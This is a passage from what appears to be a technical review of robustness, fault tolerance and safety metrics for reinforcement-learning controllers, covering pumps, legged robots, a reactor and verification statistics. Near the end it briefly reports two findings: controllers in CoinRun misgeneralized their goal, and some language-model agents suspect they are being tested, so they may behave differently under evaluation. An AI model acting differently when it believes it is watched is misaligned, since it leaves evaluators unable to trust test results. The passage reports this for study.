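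Small deviations add up quickly when actions are text. If compression changes the distribution over each word by at most 0.01 in total variation, the distance between the original and compressed policies' distributions over 50-word commands can reach $1 - 0.99^{50} = 0.39$. Because these environments accept only commands in a strict format, one wrong word can make the action fail.

They call a policy robust if its return under a perturbation rarely falls far below its average return under perturbations. By this definition, an agent that completed 57 percent of tasks before compression and exactly 2 percent after every kind of compression would be perfectly robust. They avoid this problem by reporting the uncompressed result next to the others.

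### When to read the two together

For a controller that has no memory and observes the true state, the return under changed dynamics is enough to measure reliability. Policy deviation is informative when the change can affect behaviour, through memory, retraining, false readings or a change to the network. It can then help engineers find out why the return fell, if they also run the old behaviour under the new dynamics.

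As $p$ rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the vibration-sensing controller's return falls from 8.43 to 7.36 and its behaviour shifts by 0.41. The shift made the loss smaller. The engineer can check this by running the worn pump slow at random 10 percent of the time, as often as the controller ran the new pump slow. The return is then 6.97, so the wear alone lowered the return by 1.46, and the change in behaviour recovered 0.39 of that.

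## Partial component failure

Wear makes the fast pump slightly more likely to break. When a part fails, the dynamics usually change much more than they do from wear, and often suddenly. The machine may still do its job if the controller makes good use of the parts that still work.

### How a failed part changes the dynamics

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint of a robot a health value between 0 (dead) and 1 (undamaged). The robot executes the command multiplied by the health:

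$$a^{e}_j = h_j\, a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the command to joint $j$, $h_j$ is the joint's health and $a^e_j$ is the action the joint carries out. A joint with health 0.3 loses 70 percent of its command, so if the controller commands a torque of 5 newton-metres, the motor delivers 1.5. The controller can restore the torque to 5 by commanding 16.7, if the motor accepts commands that large. If commands are limited to 20, the joint can never deliver more than 6, and other joints have to make up any shortfall.

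Many walking robots receive target joint angles instead of torques, and a feedback loop converts the gap between the target and actual angles into torque. For these robots, Zhang and colleagues multiply the target's offset from a default posture by the joint's health, so a joint with health 0 holds its default angle at full strength, much as a jammed joint would. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the torque instead, so a joint with health 0 swings freely. A health of 0 therefore represents a different failure in each paper, because a robot can stand on a stiff leg but not on a limp one.

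*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) models a locked joint separately, by confining its commanded angle to within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of a fixed position. Other failures need a new model of the physics. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues) studies a submarine reactor that has lost a coolant pump. The water then circulates only because hot water rises and cool water sinks, so the flow depends on the temperatures and on the tilt of the vessel.

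If the health values stay fixed, each combination of values defines one perturbed kernel. The uncertainty set is not rectangular, because a motor that is dead in one state is dead in all of them. A rectangular set would let the adversary disable a different leg at every step, always the one the robot was about to stand on, so the worst-case return could be far below what any real fault would cause. A budget that limits the adversary to a few bad steps is also unsuitable, because a dead motor stays dead at every later step.

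### Why failures are hard to measure

Bounds based on total variation distance give almost no information about the effect of a failed motor. In a simulator without randomness, even a slightly weak motor always takes the robot to a different next state, so the distance between the transition kernels with and without the fault is 1, its maximum. Lobel and Parr's bound then allows for a loss of everything the robot could earn after the first step. Derivatives don't help much either, because they describe small changes, and a motor that fails completely loses all its strength at once.

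The timing of a sudden fault also affects the score, because discounting gives late faults little weight. If a tester injects faults at random times in a long run, the discounted return may look good even when the controller fails every time.

Robots often have no sensor that measures a joint's condition, so the controller has to infer it from the mismatch between its commands and the robot's movements. This makes policy deviation ambiguous, because a controller that identifies the wrong joint as faulty may change its behaviour as much as one that identifies the right joint.

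Faults can also combine. Suppose the pump is replaced with two variable-speed pumps that must together deliver 10 litres a second. Each can deliver up to 10 when healthy, and the controller normally sets each to 5. If their health values are $h_1$ and $h_2$, they can deliver at most $10(h_1 + h_2)$ together, so a good enough controller can meet the demand whenever $h_1 + h_2$ is at least 1.

If each pump's health can be 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0, the station can meet the demand under all eight single faults, so a tester who damages one pump at a time would find no weakness. But the station falls short under 10 of the 16 double faults. A robot with twelve joints and the same five health values for each joint has about 244 million possible combinations.

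### A test of 14,716 conditions

Zhang and colleagues tested four simulated robots: Walker (a two-legged figure that moves in a plane), the four-legged Go2, the two-legged Cassie and the Panda arm. Weakened joints had a health of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0, which usually stayed fixed throughout an episode. The 14,716 conditions, counted separately for each task, consist of 6,180 for Walker's four tasks, 7,360 for Go2 and Cassie on flat and rough ground, and 1,176 for the arm's three tasks. The results are averages over three seeds.

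Their controller includes a network, HealthNet, that estimates the health of every joint from the last ten observations and actions. The policy receives these estimates together with the current observation. In training, HealthNet learns to match the true health values, which the simulator supplies. At test time, the policy has only the estimates of joint health, not the true values.

They compared this controller with a nominal one, trained on an undamaged robot, and with one trained on the same weakened joints but given no health estimates. The table shows some of the average returns for the walking robots and success rates for the arm.

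| Task | Nominal | Trained on weak joints | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |
| Panda, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Panda, picking up objects | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

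Training on weak joints without the health estimates helped much less than training with them, and it did not help at all with stacking cubes. However, the controller without estimates received only the current observation, while HealthNet received the last ten steps. Some of the advantage may therefore come from memory, and a controller that received the raw history might do nearly as well. In one ablation, a version with a single estimate of overall health reached 82 percent of the full method's performance, compared with 75 percent for a version whose policy received no health estimate. This suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation and that knowing which joint is weak also helps.

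The most striking result is for Cassie with six to eight weakened joints, where the average return rose from 3.94 to 40.50, or by 928 percent. The percentage is so large because the nominal controller earned almost nothing, but the absolute gain is large too. If each group pools flat and rough ground equally, the published averages and percentage gains imply approximately these returns:

| Weakened joints on Cassie | Nominal | With health estimates |
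|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 36 | 51 |
| 3–5 | 20 | 48 |
| 6–8 | 4 | 40 |

This is good evidence that the method raises average return in simulation, but it provides little information about the worst combination of faults. An average of 40.50 could mean that Cassie earned 40.50 in every condition, or that it earned 45 in nine-tenths of them and 0 in the rest because it fell over at once. The robust return would be 40.50 in the first case and 0 in the second. Apart from one demonstration on the Go2, Zhang and colleagues give no results for individual conditions, so a reader can't work out which case is closer to the truth.

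The new controller reportedly beat the nominal one in 84.2 percent of Cassie's 3,680 conditions, so it failed to do so in about 580. Some of those may be near-ties or noise between seeds, but the percentage counts a narrow loss the same as a fall.

The groups also mix mild and severe damage. Two dead joints count as low degradation, while eight joints at 70 percent health count as high.

Publishing every result would reveal the worst case only for Walker, where Zhang and colleagues tested all combinations of up to three weakened joints. For Go2 and Cassie they sampled 256 conditions for each number of weakened joints from two to eight. With eight weakened joints there are about 32 million combinations, so they tested roughly one in 127,000. For the arm they tested every choice of up to four joints but gave all the weakened joints the same health. They also don't report separate returns for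 undamaged robots, so readers can't calculate how much of its normal return each controller lost.

### Better control with a larger deviation

A controller that shifts effort away from a weak part has to change its commands, so it can have both a high policy deviation and a high return. Suppose the first of the owner's two pumps drops to a health of 0.3. The table compares three responses, with policy deviation measured as the Euclidean distance from the normal flows of 5 and 5.

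| Response | Commands | Flows carried out | Total flow | Deviation of commands | Deviation of flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 5, 5 | 1.5, 5 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Ask more of the healthy pump | 5, 8.5 | 1.5, 8.5 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Raise both commands equally | 7.7, 7.7 | 2.3, 7.7 | 10 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If the reward is the share of the demand delivered and $\gamma = 0.9$, carrying on has a return of 6.5 and each of the other two responses has a return of 10. Carrying on has the lowest deviation by both measures, so an engineer who used low deviation as a sign of reliability would choose the only controller that fails to meet the demand.

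The controller that raises both commands needs to detect only that the total flow is too low, not which pump is weak. A robot's legs are not interchangeable in this way, so locating the fault can help a walking controller more. In Zhang and colleagues' demonstration, five of the Go2's joints weakened after 1.5 seconds. The nominal controller became unstable, while the health-aware one shifted effort between joints and kept the robot walking.

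### Tests on real robots

Gravina and colleagues trained a controller for Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot. A heavy robot has less spare motor power than a small one and can't recover with very quick steps, so the controller also learned to adjust how often the robot steps. In each training run, one randomly chosen joint lost power at a random moment. Early in training, the affected motor kept 25 percent of its torque, and the simulator reduced this further as the controller improved. The controller therefore never trained on a mildly weakened motor, such as one with 60 percent of its torque.

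Gravina and colleagues measured reliability in simulation. For each of five training runs, 1,024 robots crossed stepped terrain, and each lost power in one joint after 5 seconds. The researchers recorded how closely the robots followed their speed commands and how long they stayed upright during the remaining 20 seconds, and grouped the results by joint. Knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. After a knee fault, the robot often switched to walking on three legs, while after a hip fault it could still use the affected leg for balance.

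The real Kyon kept walking on flat ground when power to a rear knee was cut. The paper shows this in photographs but does not report tracking errors or the number of trials. The test therefore shows that the controller can handle this fault on a real robot, but not how often it does.

Zhong and colleagues mounted an arm on a Go2 and had the robot pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table. They ran 20 trials for each combination of fault and table height. Each cell shows the number of trials in which the robot stayed upright, followed by the number in which it placed the object.

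| Table height | Weak motor | Dead motor | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20, 19 | 20, 18 | 19, 16 |
| 75 cm | 20, 18 | 19, 16 | 17, 14 |
| 90 cm | 19, 16 | 16, 13 | 14, 9 |

The locked joint is the hardest test because the controller had trained only on weakened motors. At 90 centimetres the robot stayed up in 14 of 20 trials, which is consistent with a true survival rate of about 46 to 88 percent. In Zhong and colleagues' examples, the weak motor is in a hip, the dead motor is in a thigh and the locked joint is in a calf, so differences between the columns may reflect the joint as much as the kind of fault.

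In five of the 90-centimetre trials with a locked joint, the robot stayed upright but didn't place the object. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to a part of the controller that limits how far the body tilts. Here, deviating from the normal posture protects the robot but keeps it from completing the task, so the deviation raises the return only if the reward penalises a fall heavily enough compared with a missed placement.

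Their simulations also show why results for each joint are useful. With a dead motor, the robot survived 80.8 percent of trials on average over six joints, but only 67.2 percent when the fault was in the front-left calf. Separate results let a reader find the lowest survival rate among the joints tested. These results cover only single faults, and Zhong and colleagues list simultaneous failures of several joints as unfinished work.

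Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) tested a double fault in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*. They trained a Go2 controller with a separate sub-network for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. A fault detector chooses which sub-network to use. In a simulation with 8,192 robots, this controller earned more reward than a single network under every fault. Its lead was largest with both hind legs disabled, when the robot has to drag its body along. On hardware, the Go2 crossed rocky ground on three legs and dragged itself over flat ground with its front legs, but these were demonstrations without measured results.

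Returns from this experiment don't measure how much a fault reduces performance, because the reward changes with the number of failed legs. For example, the robot earns reward for keeping its body at the right height only if fewer than two legs have failed, and for the height of its front hips only if exactly two have. Returns are therefore comparable between controllers under the same fault, but not between faults.

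Extending separate sub-networks to more failure conditions also requires much more simulation. Turrisi and colleagues used about 4,096 simulated robots for each condition. For a robot with twelve joints, covering every possible set of failed joints would take 4,096 sub-networks and, at the same rate, nearly 17 million simulated robots.

### A reactor without its pump

Montana and colleagues tested their controller only in simulation. Their simplified cooling system has two branches, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters that stand in for the reactor's heat output. The controller turns heaters on and off. It receives a reward of 1 for each heater that is on and a penalty if the water exceeds a temperature limit.

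The controller trained with the main pump already lost, so natural circulation is its nominal dynamics. The experiment shows that a controller can learn to run the system in this condition. It does not show that a controller trained for normal operation could still run the system after losing the pump, and it does not cover the transition from pumped to natural circulation, when the dynamics change most quickly.

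In one illustrated run, Montana and colleagues tilted the system by 35 degrees and later reduced the cooling capacity of a heat exchanger. The controller turned off more heaters in response. It could react because its inputs include the latest three temperatures in each branch, which the fault soon affected. This is again a useful deviation, but a single run isn't enough to calculate robust return.

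The main robustness test added errors to the temperature readings. After training with errors of 1 kelvin, the controller kept the water below the limit with errors of 4 kelvin, once the initial transient had passed. Like other tests of false readings, this one gives little evidence of how the controller would handle a failed heat exchanger.

They also approximated the policy with a decision tree to see which temperatures led to which actions, and found that the controller would turn on all the heaters if the two branches had very different temperatures. They argue that this is probably harmless because the physics of the system prevents such differences. But a fault changes the physics, and a failed heat exchanger in one branch could drive the temperatures apart. A tester should therefore check the policy in states that are unreachable under the nominal dynamics.

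### Finding the fault

A controller that depends on a fault estimate can fail because the estimate is wrong or late. In a simulated test by Zhong and colleagues, a new fault appeared every second, and the estimator identified the right joint within about 0.05 seconds. Gravina and colleagues found that adding a single observation from 20 milliseconds earlier gave most of the benefit of memory. Large losses of power apparently show up almost immediately in a robot's movements.

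*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, AAMAS 2026) defines the general problem. The diagnoser has the policy, a simulator of the healthy system and a record of observed states. It scores how consistent the record is with the policy and the simulator, from 0 to 1, and looks for a fault if the score is at or below a threshold. The diagnosis names the failed component, which can be an action in general or in one particular state.

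Randomness makes faults much harder to detect. Without it, one unexpected state is enough to reveal a fault. But a new fast pump sometimes breaks early by chance, within two steps about 4 percent of the time and within three steps about 6 percent. If the owner uses these probabilities as the consistency scores and sets the threshold at 0.05, the owner will suspect wear only when a pump breaks in its first two steps. This rule wrongly flags about 4 in 100 new pumps and catches only about 10 in 100 worn pumps, which have a 5 percent chance of breaking at each step.

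Intermittent faults are also harder to find than persistent ones. If a loose connection has a 10 percent chance of interrupting a motor at each step, about 12 percent of 20-step records will show no interruption. Missing states make diagnosis harder still, because several different faults may then explain the same record.

Natan and colleagues published recorded runs with faults in seven simulated environments, including balancing a pole and playing Pong. In these runs, a fault replaces the action the policy chose with another available action, either at every step or with some probability. Such faults include swapped or ignored commands, but not a motor running at 30 percent strength. Natan and colleagues did not test a diagnosis algorithm, so the runs are useful for later work but cannot be used to judge how well diagnosis performs.

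### Enduring a fault and recovering from it

A controller endures a fault if it keeps performing well while the fault is present. It recovers if its performance falls and then rises again. Li and colleagues measured recovery after a disturbance had stopped. A robot that stumbles when a motor fails and then finds a three-legged gait has recovered in a different sense, because the motor is still broken.

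*Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) describes a resilience curve, which plots a system's performance over time as it falls after a disruption and then recovers. The usual measures are the depth of the fall, its duration and the area between the curve and normal performance.

The area can be the same for a controller that endures a fault and one that recovers from it. Suppose air gets into a pump that normally earns 1 per step. One controller keeps pumping and earns 0.7 per step for ten steps until the air clears. Another stops the pump for three steps to release the air, earning nothing, and then returns to normal. Both lose an area of 3. Discounted from the start of the fault at $\gamma = 0.9$, the losses are 1.95 and 2.71, so the controller that keeps pumping has the higher return. That ranking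 suits an owner whose customers can't tolerate a complete stop, but not one who needs full flow again within five steps.

Tjhay and colleagues adapted such measures to their power-grid controller. Let $R^u_t$ be the reward at step $t$ without the perturbation and $R^p_t$ the reward with it. If the perturbation starts at $t_0$ and the run ends at $T$, the measures are, in simplified form,

$$\text{area lost} = \sum_{t=t_0}^{T} \left(R^u_t - R^p_t\right), \qquad \text{degradation time} = t_{\min} - t_0, \qquad \text{restorative time} = t_{\max} - t_{\min}$$

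Here $t_{\min}$ is the time of the lowest perturbed reward and $t_{\max}$ is the time of the highest perturbed reward after that. In one example, the reward fell for about 190 steps and rose for about 110.

Restorative time is measured up to the highest reward, even if the reward returns to normal earlier. Suppose the normal reward is 10 and the perturbed rewards are 4, 10, 10, 10 and 11. The reward returns to normal after one step, but the restorative time is four steps. If the perturbed rewards were 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the restorative time would be one step, although the reward never returned to normal. Tjhay and colleagues therefore also report the lowest and highest rewards.

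Their results show a more serious problem. The most damaging of their attacks on the controller's input data cut both its total reward and the time before the grid failed to less than 30 percent of normal. Yet it caused the fewest falls in reward per 1,000 steps (0.38, compared with 0.62 or more for the other attacks). This is probably because a grid failure ends the run, so the worst falls are never followed by a recovery and may not be counted. Any measure of recovery should be reported with the share of runs that never recover.

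The results also depend on where an analyst places the start and end of each stage. Strzoda and colleagues trained programs to place these boundaries automatically, using 457 simulated runs in which part of a wireless network failed and later came back. On similar networks, the best programs' average errors in two overall resilience measures were below 1 percent. On a simulated airport disrupted by bad weather, which was not in the training data, the errors ranged from 1.65 to 9.56 percent. The disruption eventually ended in all of these simulations, but a robot with a dead motor may settle at a lower level of performance, which makes the end of recovery less clear.

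Time and reward also leave out the effort that a recovery takes. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* measures this effort for language-model agents that do household tasks in a simulator. Its recovery cost is

$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\, g_t$$

The sum runs from step $t_d$, when the agent departs from normal progress, to step $t_r$, when it returns to acceptable progress. The ratio $\Delta\tau_t/\tau^*_t$ is how long a step takes relative to normal, and $g_t$ combines the excess planning, movement and risk in that step. Dividing by $W$, the normal amount of work remaining, makes disruptions early and late in a task comparable.

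Of the ten agents tested, Reflexion and CoPAL completed similar shares of tasks, 56.3 and 55.8 percent, but their recovery costs were 57.3 and 11.9, so Reflexion needed almost five times as much extra effort. A low recovery cost doesn't guarantee good performance. ReAct had the lowest, at 6.5, but completed only 38.5 percent of tasks. AgentEvolver's was fairly low, at 19.2, but its performance became unacceptable at a lower stress level than any other agent's. Changes designed to help an agent withstand more stress raised its completion score from 0.83 to 0.92, but also raised its recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. That trade may be worthwhile for a robot on mains power but not for one with a small battery.

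## What these metrics can and cannot show about safety

An engineer who has measured a high robust return and a low policy deviation may want to conclude that the controller is safe to deploy. The low deviation adds little, because policy distance predicts loss of return only weakly, and a controller can behave the same way in all conditions and be dangerous in all of them. The robust return is better evidence, but the conclusion follows from it only with six further premises:

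1. The reward counts everything that could cause harm.
2. An average over runs is enough to judge safety.
3. The uncertainty set contains the dynamics that the controller will meet in use.
4. The tester found the worst dynamics in that set.
5. The tester ran enough trials.
6. The controller and the machine behave in use as they did in the test.

Engineers can partly remedy the weakness of each premise, but a strong case for one premise doesn't make up for the failure of another.

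### Harm that the reward leaves out

A broken pump earns zero reward, but the reward doesn't account for a flooded basement. Suppose a breakdown causes a flood that the owner considers as bad as losing $C$ steps of fast pumping. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a chance of breaking of $p = 0.02$, the fast pump's return becomes $(1 - 0.02C)/0.118$. This is below the slow pump's 8.00 whenever $C$ exceeds 2.8, so a flood as bad as losing three steps of fast pumping reverses the ranking. A robust return that omits the flood can't show this reversal, however large the uncertainty set.

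It is hard to price every harm in units of reward, so engineers often count safety costs separately and set a limit on each. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, study this approach when the dynamics are uncertain. They look for the policy with the highest robust return among those that respect every limit in the worst case:

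$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R_0(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R_i(\pi, P) \ge d_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $R_0$ is the ordinary expected return, $R_i$ is the expected discounted sum of a separate safety score, and $d_i$ is the lowest acceptable value of that sum.

Suppose the pump's owner knows that $p$ is at most 0.025. The fast pump's robust return is then 8.16, so robust return alone favours running fast. If the safety score is $-1$ for a breakdown, the fast pump's worst-case discounted sum is $-0.025/0.1225 = -0.20$, and a limit of $-0.1$ rules it out. But a limit of $-0.25$ would allow it, even though a pump with $p = 0.025$ breaks within fifty steps 72 percent of the time. Discounting gives late breakdowns little weight in the safety sum, just as it does in the return. A limit on the undiscounted chance of failure over a stated period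 avoids this.

Many algorithms for constrained problems replace the limit on unsafe behaviour with a penalty, which they adjust until the limit holds. Ma and colleagues prove that, with uncertain dynamics, the best value of the penalized problem can differ from the best return achievable within the limit. A machine with the same transitions as their counterexample shows how this can happen. It receives a reward of 1 for each step at work, a service visit lasts one step, and a request for a visit succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 1. The worst case for time at work is that every request succeeds, while the worst case for time in service is that half of them fail.

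If the machine must spend at least 15 percent of its discounted time in service, it should request a visit in about 39 percent of its working steps, which guarantees that it works at least 74 percent of the time. But no weight on service time in the score leads to this policy, because at every weight, either never requesting a visit or always requesting one scores higher.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm enforces safety limits directly instead of adding weighted penalties for violations to the reward. They tested it on a gridworld and a simulated hill-climbing car, and found that a method that ignores uncertainty can violate the limits under the worst dynamics. Both test problems are small, and no algorithm of this kind protects against harms for which nobody has specified a limit.

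### Averages that hide breakdowns

When wear raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.05, the fast pump's return falls by 19 percent, but its chance of lasting fifty steps falls from 36 to 8 percent. Anyone who saw only the returns would underestimate the loss of durability.

One alternative, which Farhi (2025) proposes in *R2L*, is to maximise the probability that the return reaches a chosen threshold. Standard learning algorithms can do this if the state also records how much return the controller still needs. Farhi applies the method to route planning, where the aim is to arrive on time as often as possible rather than to minimise average journey time. For the pump, the extra information makes possible a policy that runs fast until it has earned enough return and then slows down.

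| Policy | Expected return, new pump | Chance of at least 8, new pump | Chance of at least 9, new pump | Chance of at least 9, worn pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 8.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always fast | 8.47 | 74% | 65% | 34% |
| Fast for seven steps, then slow | 8.28 | 87% | 87% | 70% |

If the owner needs a return of 9, running fast for seven steps is much more dependable than always running fast, although its expected return is lower. If the owner needs only 8, always running slow is best. The threshold therefore has to come from a real requirement. A high return also doesn't guarantee safety, because a fast pump that breaks at step 22 has already earned 9.

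In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) maximise the average return while keeping the average of the worst share of runs above a limit. They consider this less pessimistic than designing for the worst case. In their tests on simulated robots, it made controllers more robust to changes in the dynamics and the sensor readings. For fast pumps, the worst 5 percent of runs average 1.7 when the pumps are new and 1.0 when they are worn.

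The most direct remedy is to calculate the probability of failure. The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* (2022) does this for a system that tells an aircraft when to climb or descend to avoid another. A run scores 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the probability of a collision. Robust methods can use such a score in place of the reward. If $p$ can be anything from 0.01 to 0.05, the worst-case probability of breaking within fifty steps is 92 percent for the fast pump and 0 for the slow one. An engineer who can compute a robust return can usually compute this worst-case probability too, and it is more useful for a safety decision.

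### Conditions outside the uncertainty set

A robust return covers only the dynamics in the set, which depends on the designer's data and assumptions. The collision-avoidance policy in *Policy Validation* assumes that the aircraft can accelerate vertically at up to 1 m/s². If the true limit is 0.25 m/s², the aircraft takes longer to start climbing or descending, and the policy performs poorly in some situations. If the true limit is 1.25 m/s², the policy is slightly safer than planned. A designer who tested only limits of 1 m/s² and above would therefore have missed the poor performance at 0.25 m/s².

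Field records can show which conditions occur and how often, a description software engineers call an operational profile. In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use one to estimate the probability that a robot crashes on a mission with a randomly drawn starting state. They divide the starting states into small regions. For each region, a program calculates a zone that contains every path the robot could take from there, allowing for errors in its sensor readings. If the zone doesn't touch an obstacle, every start in that region is safe. They weight the results by how often missions start in each region. They demonstrated the method on a real underwater robot.

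The controller with the best average return over a profile may not be the one with the best worst-case return. Suppose 90 percent of a manufacturer's pumps have $p = 0.02$, 9 percent have $p = 0.05$ and 1 percent have $p = 0.30$. Running fast returns 8.27 on average, compared with 8.00 for running slowly, but only 2.70 in the worst case. At a site with gritty water, where the shares are 50, 40 and 10 percent, running fast returns only 7.27 on average. A profile recorded at one site therefore doesn't justify using the same controller at another.

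Dong and colleagues' profile describes where missions start. To cover a worn propeller or a strong current, an engineer would have to add these to the state and find out how common they are.

### Proving a bound instead of searching

Grids and adversarial searches can both miss the worst dynamics, and noise in the individual averages can also distort the estimated minimum.

If failures are rare but the engineer knows what leads to them, importance sampling can estimate their probability. The simulator makes failures more common and then gives each one less weight:

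$$\text{failure probability} \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\tau_i)\, \frac{P(\tau_i)}{P'(\tau_i)}$$

Here $f(\tau_i)$ is 1 if run $\tau_i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, $P(\tau_i)$ is the run's true probability, and $P'(\tau_i)$ is its probability in the altered simulator.

Suppose a slow pump has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at each step. Its chance of breaking within fifty steps is 0.005 percent, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no breakdowns. If the simulator raises the chance to 0.02 per step, about 6,400 of the 10,000 runs break. To correct for the higher chance, each of these counts as between 0.00005 and 0.00014 of a breakdown, and the resulting estimate of the original breakdown chance has a standard error below 1 percent of the true value. In *Policy Validation*, starting more simulated encounters from dangerous positions produced 939 collisions,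 compared with 246 from ordinary sampling.

The method requires the true probabilities as an input. It calculates what a one-in-a-million chance per step implies over fifty steps, but it cannot test whether that figure is correct.

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, prove bounds on a controller's expected total reward. They look for a function $h$ that satisfies

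$$h(s) \le \mathbb{E}\left[r + h(s')\right]$$

in every state $s$ where the run can continue, where $r$ is the reward for the next step and $s'$ is the state that follows. If the run is certain to end and $h$ is 0 in every state where it can end, then the expected total reward is at least $h(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound.

For the pump without discounting, let $h$ be 20 when it works and 0 when it is broken. A fast step earns 1 and leaves the pump working with probability $1-p$, so the condition is $20 \le 1 + 20(1-p)$, which holds for every $p$ up to 0.05. This proves that a fast pump earns at least 20 on average for any $p$ in that range, including values that a grid of tests would skip.

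For real controllers, Zhi and colleagues train a neural network to act as $h$, check whether it meets the conditions in every state, and retrain it until it does or time runs out. They also derive limits on how likely the total reward is to fall far outside the proved range. The bounds were close to the simulated results on four small control problems. The theory covers only noise in sensor readings, and it assumes that the machine's physics is known exactly and has no randomness, so it doesn't yet cover a change in friction or a failed motor. The bounds are also on reward, so they are relevant to safety only to the extent that the reward reflects it.

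### How many clean runs are enough

If a controller fails in a fraction $f$ of runs, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-f)^n$. The largest $f$ that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In the hardware trials by Zhong and colleagues, a robot with a weak motor stayed upright in all 20 attempts at the lowest table. Its true rate of falling could still be as high as 14 percent. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

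An upper limit on the failure rate applies to the mixture of conditions in the test. If a tester spreads 1,000 runs evenly over 100 perturbed transition kernels and sees no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit for the mixture is 0.3 percent. But each kernel has only ten runs, so the limit for any one of them is 26 percent. The second figure applies to a robot that will always operate under one of those kernels, for example because it always carries a heavy load. Field records have a similar limitation, since a condition that is absent from 1,000 recorded missions could still occur in 0.3 percent of future missions.

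Retraining until a controller passes also invalidates the rule. A controller that crashes in 10 percent of runs has a 12 percent chance of completing 20 runs without a crash. If an engineer trains and tests ten such controllers, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one passes. The engineer should use new runs to retest any controller that passes.

A failure rate estimated from only a few failures is imprecise. In *Policy Validation*, three collisions occurred in 10,000 simulated encounters under the optimal policy, a rate of 0.03 percent. The usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.064 percent, which includes impossible negative values. An exact calculation gives 0.006 to 0.088 percent, so the true risk could be almost three times the estimate.

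### Differences between the test and real use

Three million failure-free runs in a simulator put an upper bound on the failure rate of the simulated machine, not the real one. If the simulator's next-state probabilities are wrong by 0.001 in total variation distance at every step, the real machine could behave differently in up to 4.9 percent of fifty-step runs ($1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$), and all of those runs could be failures. More simulation doesn't reduce this figure. Sixty failure-free runs on real hardware would support a similar bound without any assumption about the simulator, as long as the runs represent the conditions of use.

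Engineers can also test a controller in a more accurate simulator than the one used to design it. *Policy Validation* recommends designing with a fairly simple model, so that the policy is less likely to depend on details that may be wrong, and testing with the most complex model the engineer can justify.

A controller may also have learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained controllers to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the controllers still avoided obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. A test that varied only gravity and friction would have missed the problem because the coin would have stayed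 in its usual place. Testers can check for such problems by moving objects that were always in the same place during training, but they have to think of the right objects to move.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that some language-model agents suspect they are being tested, so the test itself may affect their behaviour.

### How much change a controller tolerates

An engineer can start with a safety requirement, rather than an uncertainty set, and ask how far the dynamics can change before the controller violates it. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines a controller's tolerance as the largest set of deviations under which every possible run meets the requirement.

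They write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. In CarRun, a simulated car has to drive between two boundaries without crossing them or exceeding a speed limit:

$$\text{at all times,} \quad |y| < C_1 \;\text{ and }\; |v| < C_2$$

Here $y$ is the car's sideways position, $v$ is its speed, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the limits. Each run has a safety margin, the smallest gap between a measurement and its limit at any time. A negative margin means the car broke the rule. Unlike a return, the margin doesn't improve when the car does well at other times.

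Computing the whole set of tolerable deviations is intractable for such controllers, so Zhang and colleagues search for the smallest deviation that causes a violation. An outer search proposes deviations, such as stronger or weaker steering, and an inner search looks for the run with the lowest margin under each one. They compared this two-layer search with an existing tool that searches over deviations and runs together. They also tested a third version, which guides the outer search by comparing the worst run under each deviation with the worst run under nominal dynamics. The table shows the smallest violating deviation each method found, on a scale specific to each system.

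| System | Single search | Two layers | Two layers with comparison of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
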